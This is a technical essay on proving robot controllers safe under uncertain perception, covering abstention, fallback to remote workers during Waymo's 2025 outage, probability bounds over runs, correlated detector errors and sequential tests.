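If the detector stays uncertain forever, the robot waits at the kerb forever, which satisfies the safety requirement but violates the progress requirement. No controller can satisfy both requirements in this case if the robot may cross only when the detector has identified the light as green.

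One way to obtain a proof of progress is to add a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which something that should keep happening stops for good. In temporal logic, □◇ means "again and again, without end". Suppose the guard requires a green light and no approaching car. The designer can then try to prove:

□◇ (known green ∧ known no car) → ◇ (at other side)

A designer can easily choose an assumption that is too weak. For example, even if the light repeatedly turns green and the detector repeatedly gives a definite answer, those answers might come only when the light is red. It is also too weak to assume that the detector repeatedly confirms that the light is green and repeatedly confirms that no car is coming, because the two confirmations might never coincide. Both must hold at once, while the robot is at the crossing, and for long enough for it to act. The controller must also choose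 to cross. If the crossing transition and the self-loop are both available and neither has priority, the controller can keep taking the self-loop instead.

Even if we assume that the detector will always give another definite answer, the proof of progress sets no deadline. A robot that waits for a year and then crosses still satisfies the guarantee. If mud covers the camera lens, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies, although the robot is still safe at the kerb. No finite set of test runs can confirm the assumption.

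A time limit is more practical. The designer can require the robot to switch to another fallback, such as asking a person, after 60 seconds of uncertainty. The model checker can then prove that within 60 seconds the robot either gets a definite answer or asks for help. This proof assumes a working clock but nothing about the detector, and it doesn't establish that the robot will get across. Counting the seconds also makes the model larger. The earlier crossing example had at most 32 joint states, and a counter from 0 to 60 would raise that maximum to 1,952.

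The controller must never treat the end of the time limit as evidence. If it changed "a car is coming" from uncertain to false just because 60 seconds had passed, the robot would cross without any new evidence that the road was clear.

### When many robots ask for help at once

A robot can resolve its uncertainty by asking a person, if someone is available to answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

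The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so the SFCTA's figure may count stoppages rather than separate cars.

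Companies generally program driverless cars to stop when they are unsure, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the outage, but a traffic lane isn't a safe place to wait. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as such a state. He says that a car arguably belongs at automation level 3 rather than level 4 if it waits for remote help in an active lane where a human driver would not. A level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe stop without human help.

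Average demand on ordinary days is a poor guide to the number of remote workers needed, because an outage makes many cars uncertain at the same time. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if an outage raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits 15 minutes for an answer.

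An outage can also cut the connection to remote workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Smith speculated that lost connections, remote advice that the cars rejected, or poor management of the queue might explain the stalled cars. Waymo's account supports the last explanation, but the company declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has per car or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic. Without these figures, outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributed.

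The outage shows that a fallback can work well for one car but fail for a whole fleet. It tells us little about confidence thresholds, because Waymo doesn't say in its account that the cars misjudged the signals. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It also doesn't say how many of these requests prevented a mistake, so we can't conclude from its account that the cars should have driven on without asking.

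Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is better than letting a car go after a time limit, because it gives the car more evidence. But cars that hesitate less may also go when they should wait. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. There is no public evidence that the change after the outage caused these errors. But police also directed traffic by hand during the outage, so a designer who changes how cars respond to dark signals should measure both unnecessary stops and unsafe starts.

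### When the person's answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

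The car stopped and sent a question to a remote worker instead of acting on a guess, as its designers would want from a cautious system, but it then acted on the worker's wrong answer. Assumption 1 therefore has to cover people's answers as well as the detector's. The case doesn't show how often remote workers make such mistakes, and the investigation was still open when the NTSB published this account.

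A controller can combine the person's answer with its own evidence. Suppose remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. If the car's camera evidence puts the probability of active signals at 50%, a "No" lowers it to 2%. If the camera evidence puts it at 90%, a "No" lowers it only to about 16%, which is far too high to drive past a school bus, so the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. This calculation requires a calibrated probability from the detector and assumes that the worker and the detector make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same poor image, the real risk is higher.

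Derner uses a similar approach for spoken and written instructions. After the robot asks a question, the system adds the person's reply to the original instruction, estimates the probabilities again, and chooses between executing and refusing. So a "yes" doesn't automatically make the robot act. The penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction reflects the risk that an insistent person will persuade the robot to carry it out.

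## Proving the controller correct and putting a probability on the result

A robot's fallback protects it only when the detector or the person it asks admits to being unsure. For every other answer, the safety proof relies on Assumption 1, that the answer is correct. No detector satisfies this on every image, so Yang and colleagues go from the proof to a probability as follows:

1. They use a model checker to prove that the specification holds in every run in which Assumption 1 holds.
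2. They take the smaller of the two precisions, p, as a lower bound on the probability that any one committed answer is correct.
3. They raise p to the power N, where N is the number of committed answers in a run. This is their lower bound on the probability that the run satisfies the specification.

Precision was 0.983 for true answers and 0.975 for false ones, so p is the lower of the two, 0.975. In the road-crossing example the detector committed to five answers, so the bound is 0.975⁵ = 0.881. In the robot-arm example it committed to three, so the bound is 0.975³ = 0.927. With a bound of 0.881, the robot could still cross on red in about one run in eight.

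### The conditional proof

Yang and colleagues write the result of the model check like this:

M ⊗ C ⊨ (A₁ → Φ)

M is the model of the environment, C is the controller with its extra rule for "uncertain", A₁ is Assumption 1, and Φ is the specification. The symbol ⊗ combines the two machines, and ⊨ means that every run of the combined machine satisfies the formula on the right. A run with even one wrong answer satisfies that formula whatever the robot does, so the proof gives no information about such runs.

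To check the formula explicitly, a designer needs one variable for the fact and others for the report. For the traffic light, Assumption 1 then becomes:

□ ((reported green → green) ∧ (reported not green → ¬green))

The model can let the detector report anything, because the implication excludes runs with wrong reports. In the published model, the controller receives the facts themselves, so wrong reports never occur.

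For the crossing robot, the proof is short enough to do by hand. The controller crosses only if its input includes "the light is green", and the input includes this only if the detector returned true. Under Assumption 1 that result is correct, so the light is green whenever the robot crosses. The proof holds for any behaviour of the traffic light because the specification repeats part of the guard. Model checking therefore adds little here, and nearly all the doubt about the robot's safety comes from the detector.

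The robot arm may remove a red block that it has targeted, but it must never remove a yellow one. Assumption 1 ensures that the block is red, but the proof also needs a model in which no block is both red and yellow. If a block has red and yellow stripes, the detector can correctly answer true for both colours and the arm can still break the rule.

The designer also has to write the rule correctly. Yang and colleagues print the arm's rule as "¬place ∧ yellow", which normally means that the block is yellow and the arm doesn't remove it, so the rule is false whenever the block is red. They clearly meant ¬(place ∧ yellow). Both printed rules also lack the "always" operator, so they constrain only the first moment of a run. These are probably slips in the text, but a model checker would test the formulas as written.

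A correct answer can also be out of date. If the light turns red just after the camera takes an image, the robot may start to cross on red although its detector made no mistake. This can't happen in the published model, where the observation and the action belong to the same state. Huang and colleagues state the corresponding assumption explicitly for their lunar repair robot. They prove that it never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, assuming that its conclusive measurements are correct, that each action changes only what the model lists, and that nothing else changes between the last equipment reading and the start of the action.

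More powerful proof tools have the same limit. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the conditions for a valid robot movement in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The system represents uncertain quantities, such as the mass of a cup, as intervals, and certifies a movement only if it meets every condition for all values in those intervals. Fan and colleagues state that a certificate doesn't establish that the intervals contain the true values or that the robot follows its commands. It also doesn't establish that the conditions hold between the checked points or that contact follows the chosen physical laws. On a real robot arm, the system completed 13 of 15 attempts at three tasks with balls. The two failures don't necessarily contradict a certificate, because the system also runs movements that it hasn't certified but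 estimates will work.

### The precision of a single answer

If some committed answers are "true" and others are "false", the share of correct answers lies between the two precisions, so using the smaller one is cautious, possibly more than necessary. If three of the five answers at the crossing were "true" and two were "false", the product would be 0.983³ × 0.975² = 0.903 instead of 0.881.

A more serious problem is that both precisions are averages over validation images, and a robot may work somewhere the detector does worse than average. Suppose a detector's committed answers are right 99% of the time at nine crossings out of ten, but only 84% at the tenth, where the sun shines on the lamp. If the validation answers come equally from all ten crossings, the average is 97.5%. For a robot that always works at the tenth crossing, the product over five answers is 0.84⁵, or 0.42, rather than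 0.975⁵, or 0.88.

Huang and colleagues found that error rates in their physics simulation differed greatly between sources of information. Overall, 0.72% of 5,537 sensed values were wrong, but 3 of the 64 readings of what the robot was holding (4.7%) were wrong.

The precisions are also estimates from a limited sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these are approximate, but they use them directly in the bound and don't report how many answers each one is based on. If the 0.975 came from 400 answers, of which 10 were wrong, the true precision could be as low as 0.958 at 95% confidence, which would reduce the bound for five answers from 0.88 to 0.81. With 4,000 answers and 100 errors, the precision could be as low as 0.971, which would reduce the bound to 0.86.

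Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calculate Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals for the error rates of a perception system. They warn that single estimates from finite data can be badly misleading, especially for rare combinations of what is true and what the system reports. With a good detector, a report of "green" on a red light is one such combination.

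Yang and colleagues also read the thresholds and the precisions off the same plot. A designer who picks a threshold because its precision looks high is more likely to pick one whose measured precision is high by luck. Measuring the precision again on new images removes this bias.

It is better to state the result in two parts. With the invented sample of 400 answers, a designer could say with 95% confidence in the validation data that a run of five answers is safe with probability at least 0.81, if the other assumptions hold. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees in this nested form and adds a separate probability that the model fits a new environment. Yang and colleagues' formula includes a factor for the proof itself, but they effectively set it to 1, so doubts about the environment model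 don't lower their result. With separate figures, a designer can see whether to collect more data, improve the detector or correct the model.

### Multiplying over a run

The probability that all N answers are correct is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(all correct) = P(1st correct) × P(2nd correct | 1st correct) × … × P(Nth correct | all earlier ones correct)

This is true of any detector, and the product is at least pᴺ if every factor is at least p. Independent answers with precision p satisfy this condition. Validation on separate images can't show that the condition holds, because it measures how often answers are correct overall, not after particular earlier answers. For example, a robot that has just correctly seen a red light is probably still facing one, so a "green" a tenth of a second later is less trustworthy than an average "true" answer. Ravichandran and colleagues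 likewise note that an unsafe area that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next.

The theorem also requires the designer to fix in advance N, the maximum number of judgements the controller can make in one run. In the crossing example, Yang and colleagues instead counted the five committed answers after the run, which gives a higher bound to a run that happened to finish quickly. If the robot may need up to 20 answers at a difficult crossing, its bound before it sets out is 0.975²⁰, or 0.60, even if it ends up needing only five. A designer can enforce the limit by making the controller stop in a safe place once it has used all N answers, but some runs will then end before the robot gets across.

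The bound falls quickly as runs get longer, dropping below one half at 28 answers. If a robot judges three propositions per image at ten images a second and never abstains, it gives 600 answers in 20 seconds, and the bound is then about 2.5 in ten million.

For a bound of B over N answers, the detector needs a precision of at least:

p = B^(1/N)

A 99.9% bound over 100 answers therefore needs a precision of about 0.99999, or one error in 100,000 committed answers. The 2.5% error rate that Yang and colleagues used is 2,500 times higher. To demonstrate the required precision with 95% confidence, a designer would need about 300,000 independent test answers with no errors.

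### A bound that needs no independence

A designer can avoid the question of independence by adding error rates instead of multiplying precisions. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule is called the union bound. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then:

P(all N correct) ≥ 1 − Nε

For the crossing, this gives 1 − 5 × 0.025 = 0.875, and for the robot arm it gives 0.925.

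An example with 40 runs of five answers each shows why 0.875 is the best bound available without further assumptions. The first answer is wrong in one run, the second in one run, and so on, so each answer has an error rate of 2.5%. If the five errors fall in five different runs, 35 of the 40 runs are free of errors, which is 0.875, so multiplying the five success rates to get 0.881 gives too high a figure. If all five errors fall in the same run, the individual error rates are unchanged, but 39 runs are free of errors, which is 0.975.

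| Committed answers | Product, 0.975ᴺ | Union bound, 1 − 0.025N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| 28 | 0.492 | 0.300 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0 |

With an error rate of 2.5%, the union bound gives no information for 40 or more answers. For a strong guarantee, however, it works almost as well as assuming independence. A 99.9% bound over 100 answers requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 with either method.

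The union bound still needs the other assumptions. In the crossing example, the error rates of the five answers must add up to no more than 12.5% in the robot's actual runs, and validation images from elsewhere may not show whether they do. The designer must also fix N in advance, and the conditional proof's assumptions about the environment must be correct.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the union bound as a common workaround when observations at successive steps depend on each other. To keep the total failure probability below α over T steps, the designer allows each step a failure probability of α/T. Newer methods calibrate on complete runs instead, so one bound covers every step of a new run.

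A designer could treat committed answers in the same way, by recording complete runs and counting those in which every answer was correct. If 300 independent runs contained no errors, the designer could be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs under the same conditions would be free of errors. This needs no assumption about how errors within a run are related, but someone must label every answer in all 300 runs.

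The same issue arises within a single image. Bhatt and colleagues define their confidence measure as a lower bound on the probability of identifying all the objects in an image, but they derive it for one object. Their calibration images contained between five and six objects on average. Even if their average score of 0.936 were a valid bound for each object, the union bound would give a lower bound of only 0.68 on the probability of identifying all the objects in a five-object image. They also don't extend the measure over a run.

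### What abstaining changes

The conditional proof and the product both work without a third value. When the thresholds are equal, Assumption 1 means that every answer is correct, and the same theorem gives a bound for the two-valued controller from that controller's precisions.

For a given number of committed answers, abstaining raises the bound only if it raises the smaller precision. In the earlier comparison of two crossings, abstaining raises the invented traffic-light detector's smaller precision from 0.95 to 0.968 where half the images show green. The product over five answers rises from 0.77 to 0.85, but the detector then needs about 5.7 images on average to give five answers. Where only a tenth of the images show green, abstaining raises the product from 0.14 to 0.59.

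Uncertain answers don't count towards N, so a detector that always abstains has an N of zero and a bound of 1, but the robot never leaves the kerb. Designers should therefore report the answer rate with the bound.

Huang and colleagues' robot checks its work after each action. Only 68% of its judgements were conclusive after it picked up an item, and only 41% after it removed a module. None of the conclusive judgements was wrong, although the robot removed a module only 14 times. The researchers didn't test how accurate the robot would have been if it had had to decide every time, so the figures don't show how much of the accuracy came from abstaining.

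### What the bound leaves out

The 0.881 bound for the crossing covers only the safety rule, not progress. Huang and colleagues prove completion in a separate theorem, which needs more assumptions than their safety theorem. Every action must have some chance of working and of producing conclusive evidence, the planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists, and a valid plan must remain available throughout the run. Even under these assumptions, the run may end with the robot stopped if the robot can prove that no policy requiring verified preconditions could take the blocked action.

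Nobody can prove that a language model will always find a valid plan. In the physics simulation, where a language model did the planning, the robot reached its goal in 48 of 58 runs. It took no hazardous action in any of the 58.

The bound also leaves out dangers that the specification doesn't cover. The published crossing controller has no proposition about cars. If a driver runs a red light, the robot can walk in front of the car even though every answer is correct and the specification holds. Adding "no car is coming" to the guard and the specification would make the robot safer, but it would also increase the number of committed answers. If that number rose from five to ten, the bound would fall from 0.881 to 0.776, even if the new proposition had the same precision. So a designer can't use the bound to compare controllers that check different things.

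The bound also doesn't account for how much harm an error causes. The robot arm has a higher bound than the crossing robot only because its run contained three committed answers rather than five. If the arm breaks its rule, a yellow block leaves the table, but if the crossing robot breaks its rule, it may walk into traffic. The designer has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable for each.

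### Why a low bound does not show danger

The product is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't mean the robot is unsafe. It estimates the chance that every committed answer is correct, but many wrong answers do no harm. If the detector takes a green light for red, the robot waits. The robot can break the crossing rule only if it sets off on a wrong "green." If that answer were as reliable as an average true answer, the robot would obey the rule with probability at least 0.983, however many other answers the detector gave. A designer can't use this figure as it stands, because the detector has many chances to make that mistake while the robot waits at a long red light.

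In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the product of the precisions is far below the observed safety rate. According to their published rates, the robot received about 55,000 conclusive answers in 121 runs, and roughly 170 of them were wrong. With about 1.4 errors per run, the union bound gives no information, and the product is only about 0.25 for an average run. But the robot took no hazardous action in the 58 runs that used their rule for irreversible actions. With 95% confidence, the true rate of runs with a hazardous action under that rule is below about 5%.

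They also ran simpler trials in which they randomly made some sensed values wrong. In 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, the robot took no hazardous action. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. At 10%, the product would fall to 0.35 after ten values. The robot did so much better because a wrong value is dangerous only if it settles a precondition of an irreversible action. But the errors were independent, so the trials don't show what happens when one fault affects several readings.

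*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that estimates, while a robot is running, how likely the assumptions behind its safety proof are to hold. A low estimate is evidence of danger only if breaking the assumptions usually leads to failure, and the paper makes this a formal condition. Assumption 1 doesn't meet the condition for the crossing robot, because many of the possible errors only make the robot wait.

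Ruchkin and colleagues tested multiplication and other ways of combining two such estimates on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The product predicted safety better than either estimate alone, but in some ranges it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points. The researchers warn against assuming that low products are conservative.

A product of measured precisions can also be too high if the designer has overestimated them. Over 100 answers, a precision of 0.975 gives a product of 0.080, but if the true precision is 0.96, the product is 0.017.

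## Repeated looks and errors that occur together

A robot waiting at the kerb takes another image unless its detector returns true for "the light is green". While the light is red, each new image is another chance for a wrong "true", and one is enough to send the robot into the road. The risk depends on how often the detector makes this error and on whether its errors occur separately or together.

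### Sixty looks at a red light

The illustrative detector answers true on 5% of red-light images when it must choose between two values, and on 1% when it may abstain. Suppose the light stays red for n looks and errors in different images are independent. If f is the false-true rate, then:

P(robot crosses on red) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Looks at a red light | Forced to two values (f = 5%) | With abstention (f = 1%) |
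|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Over 60 looks, abstaining halves the risk that the robot crosses on red, but it still does so nearly half the time. With abstention, the robot can wait about five times as long at the same risk, taking 300 looks instead of 60. Keeping the risk below 0.1% over 60 looks would require a detector with a false-true rate of about one in 60,000.

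### Why precision does not reveal this risk

When half the images show green, this detector's "true" answers have a precision of 0.988. But if the robot arrives at the start of a red phase that lasts 60 looks, the "true" it acts on is wrong 45% of the time. The figures differ because validation counts the detector's answers on every green image, and 80% of those answers are "true". The robot stops looking after its first "true", so a green phase contributes at most one correct answer, while every look during the red phase before it could produce a wrong one.

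Two detectors can also have the same precision and very different risks. Suppose a second detector answers true on 8% of green images and 0.1% of red ones. Its precision is again 0.988, because both rates are a tenth of the first detector's. Over 60 independent looks at a red light, it sends the robot into the road in 6% of cases, compared with 45% for the first detector. But it needs an average of 12.5 looks to recognise a green light, while the first detector needs 1.25.

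Yang and colleagues add a self-loop to every state, which produces this kind of wait. They publish precisions but no false-true rate, so a designer can't use their figures to work out how long the robot may safely stand at a red light.

### When the same error repeats

Successive images from a stationary robot are rarely independent. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) expect such a robot to learn nothing new about a static scene after "more than a handful of images". If glare makes a red lamp look green in one image, it will probably do so in the next.

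In the extreme case, the conditions at the start of the wait decide every answer. Suppose glare makes the detector answer true on every red image during 1% of visits to the crossing, and it never makes this mistake on other visits. The false-true rate for each look, averaged over visits, is still 1%, but the risk over 60 looks is 1% instead of 45% because looks after the first can't introduce a new error.

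Repeated looks add no protection when persistent glare causes the same error each time. If each look has a 1% chance of a wrong "true" answer and errors are independent, the probability of three wrong answers in a row is one in a million. With persistent glare, the second and third answers repeat the first, so the probability stays at 1%.

A robot that acts on a single "true" can also face a higher risk than it would if errors were independent. With a false-true rate of 1% per look, the union bound limits the risk over 60 looks to 60 × 1% = 60%, and the risk reaches that limit if no wait ever contains two errors. Depending on how the errors cluster, the risk can be anywhere from 1% to 60%.

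Real detectors fall in between. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that detectors often fail to find the same object in consecutive frames even when little has moved, and that they can find it in one image of a stereo pair and miss it in the other. Suppose half of the illustrative detector's errors are intermittent like these and half come from glare, so that glare fools it throughout 0.5% of visits and each look on other visits has an independent 0.5% chance of a wrong "true". A robot that acts on one "true" then crosses on red in about 26% of waits of 60 looks. Requiring three in a row lowers the figure to 0.5%, but requiring ten would not lower it further, because confirmation can't remove the errors caused by glare.

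The length of a run of errors matters for missed objects too. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, if the intervals without a detection were short enough. A detector that misses the vehicle in every fourth frame may be harmless, but the same miss rate may cause a crash if the misses are consecutive and last several seconds.

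This makes it hard to derive a robot's risk from tests on single images. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. Repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead to a hazardous turn. The paper therefore requires a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. The expression can differ between conditions, because errors may cluster more in some than in others.

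Errors can also occur together within one image. Suppose the guard is "the light is green and no car is coming", the light is red, and a car is coming. If the detector wrongly reports green in 1% of such images and misses the car in 6%, the guard would wrongly evaluate as true in 0.06% of them if the errors were independent. If glare that changes the lamp's apparent colour also hides the car, the figure could be as high as 1%. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) multiply a vision-language model's probabilities for separate propositions, which assumes independence, and acknowledge that this assumption is "likely violated in practice".

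### Requiring several answers to agree

A simple remedy is to let the robot cross only after several "true" answers in a row. For the illustrative detector with abstention, the results over a red phase of 60 looks are:

| Rule | Crosses on red, independent errors | Crosses on red, persistent glare | Average looks needed once the light is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "true" | 45% | 1% | 1.25 |
| Two in a row | 0.6% | 1% | 2.8 |
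| Three in a row | 0.006% | 1% | 4.8 |

The last column assumes that the robot's answers on green are independent from one look to the next. If conditions at the crossing also determine those answers, the robot recognises the light on the first look on 80% of visits and never recognises it on the other 20%, so it needs a different fallback.

Agreement works best when correct answers last longer than wrong ones. Fränzle and Hein say they usually do, which is why engineers so often filter detections over time. But a designer needs to know something about the errors before relying on the filter, and can learn it by recording complete red phases and counting how many contain three wrong "true" answers in a row. If the count is far above what independent errors would produce, more repetitions from the same place won't help much.

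Moving the camera may help more. In Velez and colleagues' simplest model, a second look from the same spot always repeats the first result. The probability that a new look is independent rises in proportion to the distance from the nearest earlier viewpoint, reaching 100% at 3 metres. Their planner uses a learned model of this kind to weigh the information from a new viewpoint against the detour it requires.

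Velez and colleagues chose the 3 metres by experiment for detecting indoor doors, so the distance doesn't apply to traffic lights. If the sun is low behind a distant lamp, moving a few metres along the kerb may change the image very little. The designer has to measure how often errors persist between the viewpoints the robot will use.

A second sensor can fail for different reasons from the first. If two sensors each give a wrong "true" in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01%. If heavy rain or some other shared cause makes both wrong in 0.2% of cases, their joint error rate is at least 0.2%. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) presents a monitor for a system with separate camera and laser-scanner channels. Its tests were qualitative and used a model car in a laboratory, so they don't establish how often both channels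 fail together. A laser scanner can help check "a car is coming", but it can't detect the colour of a lamp.

A controller can also ask the same question in a different way. *C²Nav* (2026) describes a robot that follows spoken or written directions and uses a vision-language model to decide whether it has arrived. Stopping too early ends the task, so the controller is especially cautious about stopping. It can repeat a comparison between two images with their order swapped, and it abstains if the answers disagree. It also records each of three kinds of evidence, including a comparison with an image from earlier on the route, as for, against or undecided. Swapping the order can expose a model that favours whichever image comes first, but it doesn't help when glare affects both comparisons.

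### One error limit for the whole wait

A sequential test takes into account how much evidence each answer provides, unlike a count of answers in a row. After every look, it either stops or continues. *ConSol* (2025), a paper on saving computation in language models, summarises the classic version, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower threshold. With error limits of 5% and 10%, the thresholds are 18 and about 0.105. If the observations are independent and follow the same distribution, no other test with these error limits needs fewer observations on average.

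For the traffic light, the likelihood ratio of an answer is its probability on green divided by its probability on red:

- true: 0.80 / 0.01 = 80
- uncertain: 0.17 / 0.09 ≈ 1.9
- false: 0.03 / 0.90 ≈ 0.033

A robot that looks until it sees "green" makes a mistake that statisticians have criticised since the 1940s, and that one of them named "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recall this name and describe tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. They explain these tests as bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each look, which multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio. On a red light the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 80 + 0.09 × 1.9 + 0.90 × 0.033 = 1.

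By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever doubling their money in a series of fair bets is at most one half (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025), and the chance of ever multiplying it by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If the robot crosses only when the product reaches 1,000, its risk of crossing on red is therefore at most 0.1%, whether it looks 60 times or 6,000 times.

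Two "true" answers give 6,400, which is enough for the robot to cross. One "true" followed by four "uncertain" answers gives about 1,020, which is also enough. The arithmetic is right, because this detector abstains more often on green than on red, but few designers would want a robot to cross on that basis. They can instead give "uncertain" a multiplier of 1. The average multiplier on red then falls to 0.92, so the 0.1% limit still holds.

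A traffic light can also change during the test. After 60 looks at a red light, dozens of "false" answers will have reduced the product almost to zero. When the light turns green, the robot would need dozens of "true" answers to recover. Restarting the test solves this, but each restart is a new chance of error. A designer can start a new test at every look, run the tests in parallel, and divide the error limit among them. With 60 starting points, each test gets a limit of 0.1% / 60 and a threshold of 60,000. The robot then needs three "true" answers, and usually has them within four looks of the light turning green.

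This assumes that on a red light each look has at most a 1% chance of a wrong "true", whatever the earlier answers were. Persistent glare breaks that assumption. The product passes 60,000 after three wrong answers, and the robot crosses on red in 1% of waits instead of 0.1%.

### A sequential test in robot navigation

Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, tested a rule of this kind on a simulated robot that moves across a grid of square cells. Nothing in the simulation moves except the robot, so the tests never have to restart. The rule works as follows:

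1. The robot scans the cells around it. Each reading is the true value, +1 for an occupied cell or −1 for a free one, plus random noise of a known size.
2. For each cell, it adds up the evidence from all scans so far.
3. It certifies a cell as free once the evidence passes a threshold based on Ville's inequality.
4. It moves only if it has certified every cell that its body would newly enter. Otherwise it scans again, and it gives up after 32 scans in one place.

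Korchi and Waga allow a 5% risk of collision for the whole journey and divide it equally among the map's cells. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, each cell has an error limit of about one in five million. The union bound then covers the whole journey, however many scans the robot takes.

They ran 324 journeys on 18 maps:

| Rule | Collisions | Average scans per journey |
|---|---|---|
| One scan at each position | 8.6% | 51 |
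| Two scans | 1.2% | 108 |
| Four scans | 0% | 224 |
| Move when the estimated risk is low enough | 2.8% | 55 |
| Sequential test | 0% | 123 |

In these journeys, the sequential test was as safe as taking four scans at each position and needed 45% fewer scans. When both rules used the same route-planning settings, it needed 71% fewer scans at the lowest noise level and 14% fewer at the highest. In a further test on 12 new maps, the robot had no collisions in 216 journeys, completing 208 and running out of time on the other eight.

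Korchi and Waga then gave individual cells a persistent error, so that every scan of an affected cell was wrong in the same way. The robot completed none of 54 journeys. Repeated scans average out random noise, but they make a constant error look more certain. If the error is large enough to make an occupied cell's readings negative on average, further scans tend to add evidence that the cell is free.

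Ravichandran and colleagues allow for persistent errors in their bound on the safety of a whole journey. They set aside a third of the permitted 10% risk for situations in which the vision-language model can't detect the danger even with repeated looks. For the rest, they assume a deliberately low detection rate and apply Ville's inequality. In the glare example, the reserve would cover the 0.5% of visits on which confirmation has no effect. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how common such visits are, and repeated images from a few places are poor evidence for that.

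### Limiting the number of looks

A cap on looks is cruder than a sequential test, but it doesn't need independent errors, because the union bound applies. A detector with a false-true rate of 0.01% can look at a red light 10 times with a total risk of at most 0.1%. The illustrative detector has ten times that total risk on a single look, so no cap can bring its risk down to 0.1%.

When the robot reaches the cap, it has to switch to another fallback, because the risk would start to grow again if it reset the counter and continued. Taking fewer images has a similar effect. A robot that checks the light every two seconds instead of ten times a second has a twentieth as many chances to make an independent error, but it may notice a green light up to two seconds late.

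### Counting cells instead of looks

Fränzle and Hein require agreement between different parts of a single image. A car divides the road directly ahead into 15 grid cells, and a detector reports for each cell whether it contains a flat obstacle. The detector finds an obstacle in 85% of the cells that contain one, and reports one in 20% of the cells that don't. The obvious guard for an evasive manoeuvre, "at least one cell contains an obstacle", evaluates to true on a clear road 96.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.965.

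The car can ignore small obstacles, which it can pass within its lane or let pass between its wheels. Fränzle and Hein therefore assume that any obstacle that matters fills at least six cells. In reality there are then either no such cells or at least six, so "at least one cell" and "at least six cells" are true in exactly the same situations. The two guards differ only when the detector makes mistakes. The figures below are for an obstacle that fills exactly six cells:

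| Positive cells required | Reports an obstacle on a clear road | Reports an obstacle that is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
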